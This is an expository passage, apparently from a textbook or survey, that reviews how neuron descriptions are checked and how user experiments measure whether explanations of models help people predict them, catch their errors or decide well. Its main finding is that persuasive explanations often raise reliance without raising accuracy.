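A large network has too many neurons for people to name by hand, so researchers use other models to describe them. Typically, a program collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, and a second model proposes what those inputs have in common. This can go wrong in the same way as naming h1 "low debt", because the inputs may share several properties.

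*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each description of a neuron by using an image generator to draw new pictures of the proposed concept and measuring how reliably those pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron in an image classifier, the program had proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the first had an activation rate of 0.26 and pictures of the second 0.98, so only the second description was kept.

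In another image classifier, this method's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain probably comes from leaving out neurons without a clear preference and rejecting descriptions that fail the test. This is sensible as long as the analyst reports how many neurons remain unexplained. The test shows only what activates a neuron. Unit h3 would pass with the description "steady income", but the analyst would still have to intervene on its activation to find out whether the network uses it.

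Researchers have also trained copies of a language model to describe its activations in words. Barez and colleagues report mixed results. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. But in one study, AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents that had only the transcripts. Another study found that standard tests of such descriptions can be passed without access to the model's internals. A fluent description may therefore be a good guess from the text. One check is to replace the activations while keeping the text the same, since a description that depends on the activations should then change.

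## Measuring whether an explanation helps its reader

A loan officer could read a perfectly faithful account of a model and still decide no better than before. Finding out whether an explanation helps takes experiments with people, and researchers have measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- predicting the model: whether the officer can tell what it would decide about a new applicant
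- deciding: whether she makes more correct decisions with its help
- noticing errors: whether she can tell when the model is wrong
- trust: whether she says she trusts the model, or follows its advice more often
- satisfaction: whether she finds the explanation clear and useful

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose the officer handles 100 applications with a model that gets 80 of them right. Without explanations, she follows 90% of its correct advice and overrules 60% of its wrong advice. Convincing explanations raise her trust, so she follows 95% of the correct advice but overrules only 20% of the wrong advice.

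| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice she follows (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice she overrules (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |
| Times she follows the model | 80 | 92 |

She follows the model more often and makes four more mistakes. These explanations would improve her decisions only if the model were wrong less than one time in nine. An explanation that is merely persuasive can therefore look useful in an experiment where nearly all the advice is correct.

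*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of explanation with 45 healthy adults, who imagined having diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A program gave them advice that was right two-thirds of the time, which they could learn from feedback during practice. One group also saw rules stating, for example, the temperature above which the advice would have changed. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. The third group saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct, and neither led to more correct decisions.

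The experiment had only about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The result for rules also depended on excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Van der Waa and colleagues gave another 45 people 18 practice cases, then asked them to predict the program's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor but no better at predicting the advice. Past cases helped with neither task. The rules also made people feel they understood the program, but this feeling was essentially uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

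*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding about attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's answer. The maps helped people learn which features a network was sensitive to, but did not help them predict its answers for new images.

Julien Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2022, with 1,150 participants. People studied a classifier's answers, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its answers for new images. The maps helped when the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it classified leaves. They did not help people predict its mistakes on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. One plausible reason is that a map only shows which parts of an image influenced the answer. That can reveal a reliance on background snow, but it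 doesn't explain why the classifier confuses two animals when the map highlights the animal in both cases.

### Inductive, abductive and deductive styles

Cau, Spano and Tintarev (2020), in *Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs*, divide explanations into three styles of reasoning. The later experiments define them by what the reader has to work out:

- An inductive explanation shows similar cases and the model's answers, and the reader works out the rule.
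- An abductive explanation highlights the influential parts of the input, and the reader works out which of them caused the answer.
- A deductive explanation gives the reasons and how they lead to the answer, and the reader only has to decide whether to believe it.

"Abductive" has a different meaning here than in formal proofs. Cau and colleagues found that most user tests had used the highlighting style without the researchers deliberately choosing it.

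In the 2023 experiments, 659 people each classified one handwritten digit, and 665 others each rated one restaurant or shop review as good, average or bad. Each person saw the model's answer, which was wrong for half of the items, with either no explanation or an inductive, abductive or deductive one. For digits, the inductive explanation was the three nearest training images, the abductive one a heat map, and the deductive one a generated sentence.

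When the model was confident about a digit, people who saw similar cases agreed with it more than any other group did. They also made fewer correct decisions than people who saw no explanation, mainly because they accepted the model's errors. Generated sentences lowered accuracy too. Heat maps made people less likely to agree with the model when it was confident, without significantly lowering their accuracy, but more likely to agree when it was unsure. For reviews, the style of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

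These results are weaker than a reader might expect from the number of participants. Each style had its own eight digits, so the finding about confident errors is based on two digits per style, and some digits may have been easier to misread. For reviews, the abductive and deductive styles both displayed LIME scores, so that comparison was partly between two layouts. The clearest result may be that people took more than 200 seconds with an explanation and about 100 without one.

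The explanations ranked differently in stock trading. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) asked 184 people with little or no trading experience to make four decisions each about buying or selling a stock, and paid a bonus for correct ones. A model predicted whether the price would rise over the next week. When the model was confident, people decided correctly 43% of the time with similar past cases, 50.5% with a rule and 52.5% with highlighted SHAP scores. The paper's regression implies roughly 37% with no explanation. When the model was unsure, people did best without an explanation, deciding correctly 52.4% of the time.

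Even the best explanations only brought these beginners up to chance, or 50% accuracy, which weakens the support for Cau and colleagues' recommendation to show explanations only when the model is confident. Their account of why cases did badly is more persuasive. A person can compare four digits at a glance, but comparing a stock with three earlier dates means reading several rows of unfamiliar indicators.

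### Four forms on the same loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four ways of explaining a model's predictions on loan applications. They divided 288 people, most with little experience of lending, into six groups. One group had no help from the model, and another saw only its prediction, confidence and accuracy. The other four groups each saw this information and one form of explanation: the three most similar past applications, SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without feedback.

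None of the four forms of explanation produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. The researchers required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closest at 0.0149, followed by SHAP scores at 0.0349.

The model was right about 83% of its test data, but the researchers deliberately chose applications on which it was right only five times out of eight. People followed it as follows:

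| Model's prediction | Its confidence | Number of applications | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | 2 | 85–90% |
| Correct | Low | 3 | 44–71% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 73–85% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

Among the low-confidence predictions, people followed the wrong one more often than any of the correct ones. On average they decided 52% of the applications correctly, but would have got 62.5% right by copying the model every time. They had not learned when to overrule the model, and its stated confidence influenced them whether or not it was justified.

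A follow-up analysis separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals led people to rely more on the correct ones. But if the coefficients have their usual meaning, most of the gain in accuracy came when the model was wrong, and counterfactuals made almost no difference when it was right. That effect would be more valuable, because people find it hard to overrule a model's errors. A new experiment would have to confirm it, because the researchers had not planned this analysis.

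They also expected explanations to be more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with a questionnaire and found no difference in accuracy between people who had it and people who did not.

### Similar cases and the model's errors

Several experiments have tested Keane and Kenny's twin systems, which explain a network's answers by showing similar training cases. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two of these experiments, with 349 participants in all. When the network misread a digit, people who saw similar cases judged its answer to be more correct than people who saw none. Trust fell once the network's error rate rose above 4%.

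*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with error rates from 3% to 60%. The cases again affected only how people perceived errors.

Whether it helps to make a network's mistake look understandable depends on the reader's job. In Keane and Kenny's example of a 6 misread as a 0, a developer can see from the three retrieved zeros that the mistake was understandable. But someone checking the network's answers needs to reject the 0, and the same examples make them less likely to do so.

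Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, therefore changed which cases people see. Their method works like this:

1. Take the median of all the training images in a class, pixel by pixel, as its prototype.
2. Use LIME and a global attribution method to find the regions that matter most for that class.
3. Show the three training images of the predicted class that are closest to the prototype in those regions.

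They tested it on 98 English speakers, using digits in Kannada, an Indian script they chose because the participants would not know it. Each participant judged 36 of the network's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw cases chosen by the new method, and the other saw cases chosen by an ordinary twin system.

With the new cases, people correctly judged whether the network's answers were right or wrong 70% of the time, against 65% with the ordinary ones. They rated the network's errors as less correct (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) but did not doubt its correct answers more. They also took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. Their trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

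This is one of the few results in which a form of explanation made people better at noticing errors, and the participants had no knowledge of the subject. Every participant saw cases, so the result does not show that either kind of case is better than none. The formula that ranks the images also leaves out the digit in question, so people see typical members of the class the network chose. This makes a mismatch easy to spot but gives little idea of why the network made the mistake.

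Cases have also done fairly well against attribution maps. In 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen tested both on 320 laypeople and 11 experts who were classifying photographs with a network's help. Maps were no more effective overall than the nearest training examples. People who saw maps did worse than the network alone at telling dog breeds apart. Automatic scores used to rank attribution maps poorly predicted how well people did with them.

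### What people like and what helps them

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared explanations that gave general rules with explanations that gave examples in decisions about nutrition. The 65 participants who received recommendations with explanations trusted the program more when it gave rules, and 68% found that version more helpful. But when the program's recommendations were correct, participants scored 81% with rules and 78% with examples, a difference that chance could explain. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen rules, even though they did not clearly improve decisions in those cases.

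The paper also warns against testing people on an artificial task, such as predicting the program's answer, instead of the decision they really have to make. This warning applies to much of the evidence on prediction. An auditor may need to know how a model will treat new applicants, but a doctor treating a patient mainly needs to know whether to accept the model's advice in that case.

People can prefer explanations that help them less. In the loan study, they rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores, although counterfactuals came closest to improving their decisions. Cau and Spano also cite a 2025 study in which the explanations people found easier to understand were more misleading.

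Most of these experiments measure how well people decide with the model's help. In 2024, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people learn to decide better on their own. Their program predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. The predicted choice resembles the foil in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own skill more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

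### Explanations in a language model's words

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In a study first released in 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how such explanations affect fact-checking by 80 online workers. People who read a language model's explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though people still did not do significantly better than with search results.

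Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in a 2025 experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Also in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

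These explanations give reasons to believe an answer but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. This may not matter to a fact-checker, who can check the reasons against a source, but a refused loan applicant usually can't do that. If a language model rewrote the bank's SHAP scores as a friendly letter, the letter could be clearer than the scores and still misreport them, so someone would have to compare the two before the bank sent it.

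### Forms that few readers have tried

Papers on formal proofs usually report how many facts an explanation contains and how long it took to compute. Very few experiments seem to test whether people draw the right conclusions from these explanations. The closest evidence is on anchors, which did not reliably improve decisions about loans.

In a suitable test, a participant would read that having a guarantor is enough for approval, whatever the other facts, and then predict the decisions for all eight applicants in the loan network. She should predict approval for the four with a guarantor (001, 011, 101 and 111) and recognise that the proof does not determine the decisions for the other four. Someone who concluded that applicants without a guarantor are always refused would have misread a correct explanation, and would wrongly predict refusal for 110.

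Researchers have mostly tested explanations of hidden units by asking people what the units respond to. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants pictures that strongly activated a unit in an image network, then asked which of two new pictures would also activate it. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images made to activate the unit as much as possible. Guessing would give 50%. So people can learn what a unit responds to, but that alone does not let them predict the network's decisions.

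The choice of participants also limits the evidence. Most of these studies recruited laypeople, often online, but the likely readers of a proof or an activation table are auditors and developers. Expertise can change the result. Cau and Spano describe an earlier study that compared four forms of explanation on the task of predicting whether offenders would reoffend. When participants knew something about the subject, scores for each input met more of the researchers' criteria than the other forms did. Hatherley and colleagues' radiologists found lesions more accurately with highlighted X-rays, but they also had the training to judge whether a highlighted area deserved attention.
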